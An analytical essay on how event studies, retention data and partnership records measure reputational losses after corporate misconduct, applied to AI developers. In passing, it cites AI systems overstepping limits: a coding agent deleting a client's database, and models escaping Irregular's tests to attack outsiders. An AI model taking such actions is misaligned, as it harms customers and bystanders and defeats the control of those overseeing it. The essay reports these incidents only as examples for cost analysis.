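Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so anyone will be able to see how investors react to its next safety failure. Economists have long used share prices to estimate what misconduct costs a company, mostly through event studies. An event study compares a company's share return around a piece of news with the return expected without the news. Subtracting fines, damages and repair costs from the resulting loss in market value gives an estimate of reputational loss, the part caused by worse terms from partners and customers.

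These studies have mostly found large reputational losses when a company wronged its customers or investors, and little or none when it harmed bystanders. The few studies of AI failures are too weak to show whether those failures follow the same pattern.

### From a share price to a sum of money

A company's shares may fall on the day of an accident partly because the whole market fell. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, allowed for this with a standard formula:

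**expected return = α + β × market return**

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Both were estimated from 260 days of prices ending two days before the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

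Suppose an AI developer worth $50bn, with an α of zero and a β of 1.5, discloses an accident. The returns below are invented.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | 0% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Day of the news | −1% | −1.5% | −6.5% | −5% |
| Day after the news | 0% | 0% | −1% | −1% |

The daily returns add up to a fall of 8.5%, but the market accounts for 1.5 points of that. The cumulative abnormal return is so −7%, and 7% of $50bn is $3.5bn. Multiplying each day's abnormal return by the company's value on the previous day is slightly more exact and gives $3.4bn.

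The measured cost depends on which days the researcher counts. A short period misses information that leaks early or comes out late, while a long one includes the effects of unrelated news. Armour and colleagues used three days, starting the day before the announcement in case the news leaked. This suited the British financial penalties they studied, because regulators at the time normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the fine.

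Measuring share prices over three days would suit an AI failure less well. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, published its investigation in August and was still notifying affected organisations in September. Even if OpenAI had been listed on a stock exchange, three days of share prices in July would have missed much of the bad news.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, faced the same difficulty with American accounting fraud cases, which lasted more than four years on average. They added up the abnormal returns on the days when news of a case came out, such as the first disclosure, the start of an investigation and the settlement. Armour and colleagues warn that this can give inaccurate totals, because information leaks between those days and other news comes out on them.

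The choice of market index matters too, because news about one AI company often moves the shares of others. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, whose shares fell after Anthropic launched a legal tool in February 2026. Suppose an accident at one developer makes investors nervous about all of them, and an index of AI companies drops 2%. With a β of 1.5, the formula attributes 3 percentage points of the developer's fall to the market, although the accident caused those as well, so the study would understate the damage.

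If a company's rivals gain from its accident, the stock index used for comparison rises and the damage looks larger than it was. AMD's shares, for example, rose in July 2020 when Intel announced delays to its new chips. Researchers can leave close rivals out of the index or compare the company with the whole market, though large AI companies now make up part of the market too.

### What remains after fines and repairs

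The fall in value includes every cost that investors expect, so the next step is to subtract the costs that have nothing to do with reputation:

**reputational loss = total loss − fines − damages − repair costs**

If the developer in the invented example eventually pays $0.3bn in fines, $0.8bn in damages and $0.4bn for repairs, the remaining $2bn of the $3.5bn is the estimated reputational loss.

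The $2bn may include losses that have nothing to do with reputation. If investors expected the accident to lead to regulation that would cost the developer $0.7bn, and expected the developer to lose $0.5bn of profit by withdrawing a risky product, only $0.8bn is left for reputation. Investors may also have overestimated the damages from a lawsuit. If they expected $1.3bn, another $0.5bn of the $2bn comes from that overestimate, which leaves $0.3bn for reputation.

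The estimate can be too low as well, if the accident also attracts buyers by revealing an unexpectedly capable model.

Researchers can test for some of these errors. Armour and colleagues checked whether investors were reacting to the loss of profits from the misconduct. They compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling customers unsuitable products, with misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect confidential information. If lost profits explained the reaction, share prices should have fallen more after the profitable misconduct. They found no significant difference, although they had only 26 cases to compare.

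Expected regulation is harder to separate from reputation. A new law would usually affect a developer's rivals too, so a fall in their share prices would suggest that investors expected one. But those prices might also fall because investors thought the rivals' systems had the same fault.

Karpoff and colleagues include more in reputational loss than the formula above does. Besides lost sales and higher borrowing costs, they count the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. They also make a deduction specific to accounting fraud. If a company had exaggerated its assets or profits, it was never worth its old share price, so they subtract the part of the fall that corrects the error.

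### Harm to customers and harm to bystanders

Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 cases that American authorities brought against companies for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with full data lost an average of 38% of their value. Of their combined loss of $152.5bn, $37.4bn came from the correction of inflated share prices and $13.6bn from fines and shareholder settlements. The remaining $101.5bn, two-thirds of the total, is the estimated reputational loss, about seven and a half times the legal penalties.

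Fraud is probably close to a worst case, because the managers had deceived investors, who set the share price, and investors then had reason to doubt everything else the company told them. An AI accident at a company with honest managers would give investors much less reason for doubt. The $152.5bn total is also a poor guide to the typical company's loss. The median loss was only $21.5m, and a few very large companies account for most of the total.

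*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost significant market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% on the first reports of allegations. In cases with data on penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value and the loss in share value averaged 0.62%, so subtracting the penalties leaves no reputational loss.

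*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, then applied the same analysis to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than they had after the earlier violations, and the average reputational loss was again statistically insignificant.

Comparing fraud with pollution is a rough test because they differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. Armour and colleagues had a better test because they could compare the two groups of victims within a single system of regulation. They began with 341 British enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed cases with leaks, unclear compensation, a change of owner or other company news at the same time, which left 40. The table gives the averages for these 40 cases as a percentage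 of each company's value.

| | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left after payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that harmed third parties paid higher fines on average, yet their shares rose slightly, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect relief among investors who had feared that a company was cheating its customers and then learned of something less threatening.

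Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of a company's value. Armour and colleagues describe it as nearly nine times the fines, but it was about five times the combined total of fines and compensation.

The result for third parties is less certain than it looks in the table. With 14 cases, the average has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so the data are compatible with a reputational loss of 1.5%. The misconduct in this group was also fairly abstract, mostly weak controls against money laundering, failures to report transactions, and market misconduct such as trading to move a share price. Investors might react more strongly to an accident with identifiable victims.

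Still, the British result and the pollution studies agree, and both fit the earlier decision rule, which counts only a partner's own losses. Armour and colleagues conclude in VoxEU that regulators should penalize harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers or investors, because harming third parties does so little damage to a firm's reputation.

### How far this carries over to AI

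AI failures can harm customers, as when a coding agent deletes a client's database, or strangers, as when models got out of Irregular's tests and attacked them. If AI failures follow the British pattern, the deleted database should damage the developer's reputation more than the attacks on strangers, even if the strangers lost more money.

Harm to bystanders may matter more to an AI developer's customers than to a bank's. Depositors have little reason to fear for their savings when a bank fails to report its transactions properly, but an AI agent that attacks strangers may also be a risk to customers. Investors would then expect some customers to leave or ask for better terms, even before any customer had lost anything.

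AI developers may be unusually exposed to reputational losses when the victims of a failure are their own customers. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises the other side could not easily enforce in court. A business that buys access to a model depends on many such promises, because it cannot inspect the model in much detail and a contract can hardly list everything an agent must not do.

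AI failures also differ from pollution in that the legal penalties are uncertain. Polluters paid large penalties, so they bore a substantial cost even though their reputations hardly suffered. Nobody yet knows how far courts will hold an AI developer responsible for what its agents do to strangers. If the penalties and the reputational loss are both small, the developer will bear little of the harm from such a failure.

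That legal uncertainty would also distort an event study. A developer's share price might fall sharply because investors feared a huge court award. If the court later awarded very little, the residual method would subtract only that small award from the loss in market value and count the rest as lost reputation.

### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, with larger effects at small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures had the greatest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

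The ranking loosely fits the distinction between customers and bystanders. An inaccurate answer usually harms the person using the service, while an unfair system often harms people who never chose it, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. But safety and privacy failures can harm either group, so a direct test would have to classify each failure by who was harmed.

A few severe accidents could also change the ranking, because each of the four types would have only 30 failures if the 120 were divided evenly. Nor does the ranking show how far apart the types are. A company deciding how much to spend on safety would need to know whether a safety failure costs 0.2% of its value or 2%.

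*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger effect. Across five American financial companies, the average cumulative abnormal return was −21.04%, which the paper describes as short-term. For a bank worth $100bn, that would be a loss of $21bn. The average fall is about eight times the one Armour and colleagues found when British companies had wronged their customers or investors, and not far below the average one-day fall of 25% when accounting fraud first came to light.

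A single company can heavily influence an average of five. If one had lost 80% of its value, the other four would need to have lost only about 6% each to produce the same average. The losses could also reflect several incidents at each company, or other bad news at the same time.

Durongkadej and colleagues report that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, but a company in financial trouble might also cut corners on its AI systems, and its shares would be more likely to fall even without an incident. It would be useful to check the five returns separately, alongside everything else the companies announced on those days.

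The incidents also reduced the value of the wider financial industry by an estimated 0.13% over three days. Some spillover is plausible, but financial shares often move by more than that in an hour, so the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary movement unless the estimate combines a large number of incidents.

### A warning from research on cyberattacks

Researchers have studied cyberattacks for much longer than AI failures, and across far more cases, but they still disagree about the average effect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines incidents from 2012 to 2022. An earlier version of the research, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), lists 119 companies and uses a three-day period around each incident.

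The average abnormal return was −0.89%, similar to the result in earlier research. With the usual statistical test, the chance of seeing such a result if cyberattacks had no effect was well below 1%. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected the test for two biases, the average was no longer statistically significant.

One of the biases comes from how researchers estimate the normal variation in share prices. They often use a quieter period before the news, but prices tend to swing more widely in both directions when news breaks. An average change that would have been unusual in the quiet period may therefore be ordinary around an attack.

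The other bias arises because similar companies' shares move together. If attackers hit ten software companies in the same week and software shares happen to fall, the ten losses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, grows by a factor of

**√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

where N is the number of events and ρ is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. With 100 events and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is about 1.7. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is then only about 1.7 from zero, which most researchers would not call significant.

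AI failures are likely to be disclosed close together, at times when investors are also changing their minds about AI companies in general. This happened in the summer of 2026, when several laboratories disclosed intrusions within weeks of one another. A study that treated each disclosure as independent would be too confident in its result.

The best estimate for cyberattacks is still a loss of 0.89%. It is no longer statistically significant because the uncertainty is too large to rule out zero, but this does not prove that cyberattacks are harmless. Average losses were larger for data breaches (1.3%) and for incidents at health companies (5.2%). The data breach figure fits the pattern in the misconduct studies, since a breach often exposes customers' information. However, Maréchal and colleagues tested many types of incident, industries and company characteristics, so some are likely to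 appear significant by chance.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025), however, does find an average effect across 776 incidents at listed American companies over the same years. Companies lost an average of $309m in market value on the day of the news and $619m over three days. The falls were larger when the attack was severe, when it was the company's first, and when influential outlets such as CNN or the Financial Times reported it. The dollar average is a poor guide to a typical company's loss because very large companies can skew it, since a fall of only 0.1% at a company worth $1tn is $1bn.

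*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports that American companies had to file about cybersecurity incidents important enough to matter to investors. Between the day before the report and five trading days after it, share prices fell by an average of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2bn lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are not adjusted for market movements, so a general fall in small companies' shares could explain part of the difference.

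Even so, Song and colleagues found the same difference with AI failures, and Armour and colleagues found smaller proportional losses at larger British companies. Many of the most important AI systems belong to very large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, where a standard test could miss a real loss. Suppose a company is worth $3tn and its abnormal return typically varies by 1.2% a day. Over three days, a single failure would have to remove about 4% of the company's value, or $120bn, before the test could distinguish the fall from chance. The test would therefore miss a reputational loss of $5bn, which is very large by most standards.

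### Developers without listed shares

OpenAI, Mercor and Irregular have no public share price, so outsiders need other evidence of reputational cost, much of which is private. In *Mapping the unknown*, an article from the consultancy Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) write that nobody knows the full financial cost of AI incidents because no consistent system exists for tracking them. They propose recording the type of failure, its causes, and its direct and indirect costs. Their framework concerns the American financial sector, and they have not yet tested it with people who work there.

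Contract renewals measure partner choice more directly than a share price does, but the renewal rate may also change for reasons unrelated to the failure. Suppose a developer's rate falls from 90% to 84% after an accident, while its competitors' rate falls from 90% to 88%. Subtracting the competitors' fall of 2 points from the developer's 6 leaves 4 points that the accident may explain. If the accident also damaged trust in the competitors, 4 points understates its effect, just as a contaminated index distorts an event study. Renewal rates also miss customers who renew but send less work, and prospective customers who chose another developer.

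Some customers stay only because the developer offers them a discount, so researchers have to consider renewals together with prices. The best comparison is between what similar customers paid before and after the failure, adjusted for changes in competitors' prices. List prices are of little use because large customers negotiate their own. Even negotiated prices don't include concessions such as a right to inspect logs or a promise to pay for any damage, which may cost the developer more than a discount would.

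A private company's valuation resembles a share price, but it changes only when the company raises money or someone buys existing shares. It can also stay high while the company accepts worse terms, because a nervous investor may agree to a high valuation in return for being paid first if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Loans are easier to compare. If lenders charge an extra half a percentage point on $10bn after an accident, the developer pays $50m more a year. But a lender that can seize chips if the developer stops paying has less reason to care about the developer's reputation, so an unchanged interest rate would not show that trust was unharmed. Adding a fall in valuation to the value of lost renewals would count some of the same loss twice, because investors pay less for a company when they expect it to lose customers.

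Insurance comes closest to including bystanders. An insurer that covers claims by strangers has to estimate how often a developer's systems will harm them and how much courts will award. Researchers could compare the premium, the deductible and the kinds of accident the policy excludes before and after a failure. But harm that nobody can sue over costs the insurer nothing. An insurer may also stop covering AI accidents, which would leave no premium to compare.

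Hiring data can show whether a failure has damaged a developer's reputation among people who understand the technology well. A developer could compare how many candidates accept its job offers, how many safety researchers resign, and how much it has to pay to replace them before and after the failure. These figures don't count employees who have lost confidence but are staying until their shares vest. They may also understate the damage because some safety researchers could join after an accident to help fix the problem.

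Researchers can use surveys to measure reputation directly, without waiting for contracts to expire. Surveys are most useful when they put the same questions to the same buyers before and after a failure, and also cover competitors. They do not show what the buyers will do. The manager who answers may not decide on the contract, and can say that safety matters more than price without having to act on it.

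## How much companies weigh reputation when they choose and keep partners

Experiments that vary a company's reputation, and records of partnerships formed or ended, come closer than surveys to showing how managers decide. Reputation clearly affects which companies get chosen, but its effect on existing partnerships is harder to find. Nearly all of Arthur Andersen's clients stayed through five months of scandal, and the security company CrowdStrike kept most of its business after a faulty update crashed computers around the world.

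### Choosing a new partner

Dollinger, Golden and Saxton (1997), in *The Effect of Reputation on the Decision to Joint Venture*, asked people to play the chief executive of a company considering an alliance. They varied the other company's reputation, using categories adapted from Fortune magazine's survey of corporate reputations, and asked participants whether they would go ahead. Because the researchers set the reputation themselves, differences in the answers should reflect reputation rather than some other quality that well-regarded companies tend to have.

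Reputation affected participants' decisions about partnering with both suppliers and competitors. The reputations of a company's products and management mattered most, and participants sometimes let a strong reputation in one area make up for a weak one in another. An AI developer with an admired model might therefore win a contract despite a reputation for careless management.

The effect also depended on how each participant handled information, and some participants' habits could suppress it. Two managers who read the same accident report may therefore decide differently even if their companies face the same risk.

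The experiment is better evidence that reputation can matter than of how much it matters in practice. Participants lost nothing if the imaginary venture failed, and a joint venture is a closer relationship than most contracts for AI software.

A more useful study of AI buyers would offer them pairs of suppliers that differ in price, performance and safety record, and find the price difference at which they switch. If buyers were indifferent between a developer with a clean record at $1.2m a year and an equally capable one with a recent intrusion at $1m, the clean record would be worth $200,000 a year to them. A survey in which 80% of buyers ranked safety first would not give that figure. The study's results would still need checking against signed contracts, because people spend more freely in hypothetical choices than when the money is their own.

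Records of real partnerships avoid that problem but have another, because companies with good reputations differ from the rest in many ways. Stern, Dukerich and Zajac studied 325 partnerships that large drug companies and new biotechnology firms formed between 1990 and 2003, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Big Pharma Wants in a Partner* (2013). They distinguished reputation, which comes from the quality of past work, from status, which is a position in an accepted ranking. Because a new firm has little record of its own, they measured reputation by the publications and citations of its founder or top scientist, and status by the academic ranking of the university that person attended.

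Firms whose scientists did better on either measure were more likely to form an alliance and tended to form it earlier. Firms that were high on both measures got an extra advantage, and firms that were low on both suffered an even larger extra disadvantage. Stern attributes this to managers judging quickly when the signals agree but having to analyse the case when they conflict.

*Unmixed Signals* draws that explanation from research on how people form impressions. The explanation suggests that potential partners would respond differently to famous and little-known AI companies after the same accident. A famous developer would have high status but a damaged reputation, so potential partners would probably examine what happened before deciding. A little-known supplier would have both low status and a damaged reputation, and potential partners might reject it without examining the accident.

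The drug companies may have been responding partly to the science itself. A firm whose scientist had many citations probably had more promising drugs to offer, and a buyer who could assess the drugs would have chosen that firm without knowing the scientist's reputation. Citations also measure skill, not caution or honesty, so the study is a better guide to how clients choose a capable AI tester than to how they react when that tester has an accident.

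Companies also learn about each other by working together. In *Social Structure and Alliance Formation Patterns*, Gulati (1995) studied alliances in several industries between 1970 and 1989. Companies tended to form alliances when each needed what the other had, and when earlier alliances already connected them, directly or through the wider network. Gulati proposes that these connections help because companies can learn through them how capable and reliable a possible partner is.

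If companies rely less on reputation once they have their own experience with a developer, a safety failure should hurt the developer more with new customers than with old ones. A new customer knows the developer mainly from the news, while an old one may have used its models every day for two years without trouble. But repeated partnerships don't necessarily show trust. Two companies may work together again because they have already adapted their systems to each other and switching would cost more.

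### More partners, but weaker ones

Sullivan, Haunschild and Page (2007), in *Organizations Non Gratae*, examined the networks of 200 large American companies after illegal or unethical acts. The quality of the companies' partners fell, and it tended to fall further when the act was less socially acceptable. The networks also became less prominent and less cohesive, which roughly means that the companies had weaker links to important firms and their partners had fewer links with one another. Sullivan and colleagues had expected this because the best partners can most easily find other partners, so the offender has to replace them with weaker ones.

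An earlier working paper from the same project, covering 208 companies, found that the number of partners rose after unethical acts while their quality fell. Both can happen at once. For example, if a company has five partners rated 9 out of 10 and five rated 5, their average rating is 7. If two of the partners rated 9 leave and four rated 4 join, the company has twelve partners with an average rating of 5.7. The number of partners alone would not show the harm done by the scandal.

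The same caution applies to the growth in Mercor's customer count, because the new customers may be smaller or less demanding than Meta was before it paused its work with Mercor.

How much a lost partner matters also depends on the kind of tie. Researchers often map relations among large American companies through the directors they share. A company can give up a shared director easily, because only one person has to leave one board, while ending a supply contract can cost millions. Companies would therefore cut ties through directors after a scandal much more readily than they would end contracts. The loss of shared directors would be good evidence that companies fear being seen with an offender, but weak evidence that customers will stop buying from it.

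### Why an ally might stay

Bruyaka and colleagues theorize that whether a company abandons an ally in trouble depends on the balance between forces that hold the partnership together, chiefly trust and commitment, and forces that disrupt it. When the risk of disgrace is low, they expect the partner to stay because it would lose more by leaving. As the risk rises, doubts about the troubled company weaken the partner's trust, and fear of sharing the disgrace gives the partner another reason to leave.

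A company's fear of being tainted by its partner's reputation can damage the partnership even if neither side leaves. The nervous company may spend money on protecting its own image and put less effort into the joint work, giving the other company less reason to value the relationship. The fear has some basis, since Bruyaka and colleagues cite research in which companies suffered reputational penalties for sharing directors with companies accused of financial reporting fraud.

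Earlier studies disagree about whether an accident damages a company's partnerships. Some suggest that partners help the company and the relationship becomes stronger, which is one way to interpret Toyota's investment in Uber after the Tempe crash. Others suggest that partners expect less in return and may leave.

Bruyaka and colleagues argue that whether an alliance survives depends partly on how much the partners need each other's resources, how closely past dealings have bound them, and how similar they seem. These factors all help an alliance to form, but none is certain to save it. Managers may sympathise with a company like their own, for example, but outsiders may also assume that two similar companies have the same faults, which gives the innocent one a reason to keep its distance.

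The theory covers alliances in which both sides commit time and resources to joint work, and excludes short-term, arm's-length contracts. It therefore fits Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI better than a small business's monthly subscription to a model. It also assumes that the partner wasn't already thinking of leaving. That is doubtful for Meta, which already owned part of a Mercor competitor when it paused its work with Mercor.

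In the later study of American airlines, Bruyaka and colleagues found that bad press did more than the event itself to break up alliances. Stronger external corporate governance, meaning supervision of a company's managers by outsiders such as large shareholders, made coverage harsher but weakened the event's effect on whether partners left, just as high status did. Perhaps journalists saw a failure at a well-supervised company as a bigger story, while partners trusted the supervisors to get the problem fixed.

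If this carries over to AI, Anthropic's Nasdaq listing could make it both harder and easier to keep partners after an accident. Public shareholders and analysts now watch the company closely, so its next accident may attract worse headlines than the same accident at a private developer. But its partners may also be more confident that somebody will demand repairs. Since bad headlines themselves lead partners to leave, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

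### Arthur Andersen's clients

Arthur Andersen's collapse is the best-documented case of partners leaving a disgraced firm, and it looks at first like strong evidence that reputation matters. *Should we stay or should we go* (Jensen, 2006) used event-history analysis, which estimates how a characteristic changes the chance that a client who hasn't yet left will leave at a given moment. Pressure from investors and analysts made clients more likely to leave, as did earlier departures by other clients.

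Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, similarly found that the clients that left sooner had more analyst and press coverage, more institutional shareholders and more active trading in their shares, and had recently raised more cash by selling securities. A company that often raises money from investors has good reason to care about its auditor's reputation. Most of the clients that left sooner moved to another of the five largest audit firms.

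But about 95% of the clients in Barton's sample changed auditors only after prosecutors indicted Andersen. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) gives a timeline for 407 clients that moved to one of the four remaining large firms.

| Date | Event | Clients that had changed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2001 | Enron announced that it would correct its accounts | 0 |
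| 10 January 2002 | Andersen disclosed that it had shredded documents | 0 |
| 14 March 2002 | Prosecutors indicted Andersen | 5 |
| 15 June 2002 | A jury convicted Andersen | 287 |
| 31 August 2002 | Andersen stopped practising | 407 |

Only five of the 407 clients switched auditors in the five months when Andersen's reputation was collapsing but its survival was not yet in serious doubt. Another 282 switched in the three months after the indictment, when clients also had to consider whether Andersen would survive to complete the next audit. All of them had to leave by August. Jensen's and Barton's results therefore explain which clients left first much better than whether clients would have left if Andersen's survival had been secure.

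The timeline probably understates how many clients wanted to leave before March. Companies whose financial year ended in December would have been mid-audit in January and February, an awkward time to change auditors, so some boards may have decided to leave weeks before they did. Blouin and colleagues also had to exclude clients of the New York, Houston and Chicago offices because they could not tell where many of the staff had gone. Clients in Houston, where Enron was based, may have reacted differently.

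Of the 407 clients that dropped Andersen, 226 moved to the firm that had taken over the Andersen office that had audited them, so they presumably kept much of the same team. Casella Waste Systems, for example, hired KPMG in May 2002 because it expected its Andersen auditors in Boston to move there. When the Boston office joined PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) instead, Casella dropped KPMG within a month and followed the team.

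Switching costs partly explain why some clients followed their Andersen team to a new firm. A US government report estimated that finding a new auditor and familiarizing it with the business would add costs of at least 17% of the first year's fee. Clients were more likely to follow their team if Andersen had served more companies in their industry and state than any other auditor. Companies that investors would find harder to monitor, and those with a large outside shareholder, were more likely to break with their team completely.

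Under the decision rule used earlier, following the team saves most of the switching cost, K, and removes most of S, the damage from being seen with Andersen, because the name disappears from the accounts. It lowers p, the chance of another bad audit, much less, since the same people do the work. For these clients, the disgraced name was probably a bigger problem than the auditors themselves, which may have been reasonable, because an audit team in Philadelphia had nothing to do with Enron.

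Cutting all ties with its Andersen team did not reliably improve a company's accounts either. Blouin and colleagues measured how aggressively companies used accounting judgements to raise their reported profits. Among the most aggressive companies, those that cut all ties were still more aggressive than average a year later, while those that followed the team to its new firm had become more moderate.

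### An auditor that clients expected to survive

A Japanese case gives a better idea of what clients do when a disgraced firm is expected to survive. In *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate in Japan, which audited the cosmetics company Kanebo while Kanebo overstated its income by about $1.9bn. Three ChuoAoyama auditors faced criminal charges. In May 2006, Japan's regulator ordered the firm to suspend most of its business for July and August.

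Investors almost never sued auditors in Japan, so clients had little reason to worry that lawsuits would drain the firm's money. Skinner and Srinivasan also give several reasons to think people expected the firm to survive. Its partners weren't leaving, for instance, and the regulator had timed the suspension to begin after the annual reporting season. About a quarter of the clients left anyway. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, which fits the American evidence.

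The clients that left by choice in 2006 apparently wanted new audit partners as well as a new firm. None of the partners who had signed their accounts before the switch signed them afterwards. When PwC's affiliate decided in February 2007 to close, after another accounting scandal, many of the remaining clients followed their partners to new firms.

The quarter may still overstate the effect of reputation alone. Many clients had to hire a temporary auditor during the suspension, so they had already done part of the work of switching. A company that has spent weeks explaining its business to a new firm may have less reason to go back. But the Japanese accountants' institute discouraged competitors from poaching clients, and other auditors had limited capacity to take on work at short notice. Without those obstacles, more clients might have left.

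### CrowdStrike's customers stayed and bought less

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike had harmed its own customers, the kind of failure that the share-price studies found most damaging to a company's reputation.

Few of CrowdStrike's customers left. At the end of January 2025, its gross retention was 97%, according to Latka, a database of software companies. Gross retention is the share of last year's recurring revenue that a company keeps from the same customers, not counting any increase in what they buy. Net retention, which includes those increases, fell from 119% to 112% over the year.

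CrowdStrike began the year with just under $3.5bn of recurring revenue, so those seven points of growth would have added roughly $240m a year. The outage may not explain all of that shortfall, because customers who already own most of a company's products have less left to buy. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products and credits after the outage to persuade them to stay. Those concessions account for some of the lost growth, and the 97% partly reflects them.

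The damage faded over the next two years. Net retention recovered to 115% by January 2026, according to Market Inference's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026). Recurring revenue grew 20% in the year to July 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025) and 25% in the following year, to $5.84bn. By then the company was also adding a record amount of business from new customers (CrowdStrike, 2026). If the outage had put off companies that knew CrowdStrike mainly from the news, most of that effect had evidently gone two years later.

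CrowdStrike's customers had several reasons to stay that Andersen's clients lacked. Nobody expected CrowdStrike to close. A security program also runs on every computer in a company, and replacing it takes months of testing. Changing auditors was easier, particularly for a client that could take its old team along. And an audit, however careful, is of little use to investors who don't trust the auditor, while CrowdStrike's software kept stopping attacks whatever people thought of the company.

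The cause of the failure mattered too. CrowdStrike's bad software update was embarrassing but easy to understand, and the company could reduce the risk of another by testing updates more carefully and releasing them to a few computers at a time. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

### Where buyers have few alternatives

There are few leading AI developers, but they buy training data, testing and other services from a larger number of smaller firms. The evidence above applies differently to the market for leading developers and the market for their suppliers.

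| Finding | Leading AI developers | Their smaller suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation influences the choice of a new partner (Dollinger and colleagues, Kellogg Insight) | Fits partly, because buyers choose among a few famous names | Fits well, because many young firms compete for a few large clients |
| Old ties lead to new ones (Gulati) | Fits well, since the same few companies already supply, finance and buy from one another | Fits fairly well |
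| Good partners leave and weaker ones replace them (Sullivan and colleagues) | Fits poorly, because a developer can't easily replace its chip or cloud providers | Fits better, because a supplier can turn to smaller clients |
| Clients in the public eye leave first (Jensen, Barton) | May predict the order of departures, but not how many there will be | The same |
| Customers stay but buy less (Latka) | Fits well | Fits less well, because clients can replace many suppliers quickly |

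Auditing comes closest to the market for leading models in the number of firms, since large American companies had only four big auditors to choose from after Andersen closed. If thousands of clients try to switch at once, the remaining firms may not have enough staff to accept them. AI developers could similarly run short of computing power. Anthropic already had too little in the spring of 2026, so it would have had trouble serving a rush of customers from OpenAI.

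Unhappy AI customers have more flexibility than Andersen's clients did. A company normally has one auditor for its accounts, so it must either stay or leave, but many AI customers can move a tenth of their work this week and another tenth next month. They will therefore probably leave more gradually, and much of the damage would show up as slower growth, as it did at CrowdStrike.

Andersen's clients left in large numbers only once they had reason to doubt that the firm could keep serving them. A court order or a long shutdown of its models could raise the same doubt about an AI developer, as the export restrictions of June 2026 may briefly have done for Anthropic's customers. After a week without service, a customer might start looking for a second supplier even if it had barely reacted to the developer's attack on strangers.

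## Where a company's reputation differs from a person's

When Arthur Andersen collapsed, more than half of the 407 clients in the timeline above dropped the firm's name but apparently kept many of its auditors. They couldn't have done that with an individual accountant, whose name and conduct belong to the same person. Unlike the players in the models of cooperation, a company can change its staff, managers, owner or name. Its partners may therefore punish people who did nothing wrong or trust people who haven't earned it.

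### A name that outlives the staff

An engineer who plans to leave an AI developer next month has little personal reason to protect its reputation, but the economist David Kreps explained in 1990 how someone in that position might still behave well. According to *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a wiki page about his essay, models of repeated dealings normally need players who stay long enough to suffer for cheating. In Kreps's model, only the company's name has to last. A seller buys the name, trades under it for a while and sells it to a successor. The seller gets the purchase price back only by keeping the name clean, because an abused name is worthless.

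Leaving interest aside, honesty pays when

**N > C**

where N is the price of the name and C is the extra profit from cheating. If cheating brings in $3m and the name would sell for $5m, the seller stays honest. If the name would sell for only $2m, the seller cheats. The name has a price only because customers expect its next owner to be honest too. If they stopped expecting that, nobody would pay for the name, every seller would cheat, and the customers would be right.

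Employees of AI companies rarely own the company's name, but many own shares. An employee with $2m of shares that can't be sold yet loses $200,000 if a scandal lowers the price by 10%. The same employee gains from skipping a safety test if investors care more about an early launch. Share prices have barely reacted when companies harmed bystanders, so this incentive probably protects customers much better than bystanders.

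Researchers could test Kreps's idea by comparing companies whose departing managers must keep their shares for several years with companies whose managers can sell at once. If the idea is right, the first group should have fewer failures that began in a manager's last months. Serious accidents are too rare for this comparison, so researchers would have to use near misses, which companies seldom publish.

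### Reputations for sale

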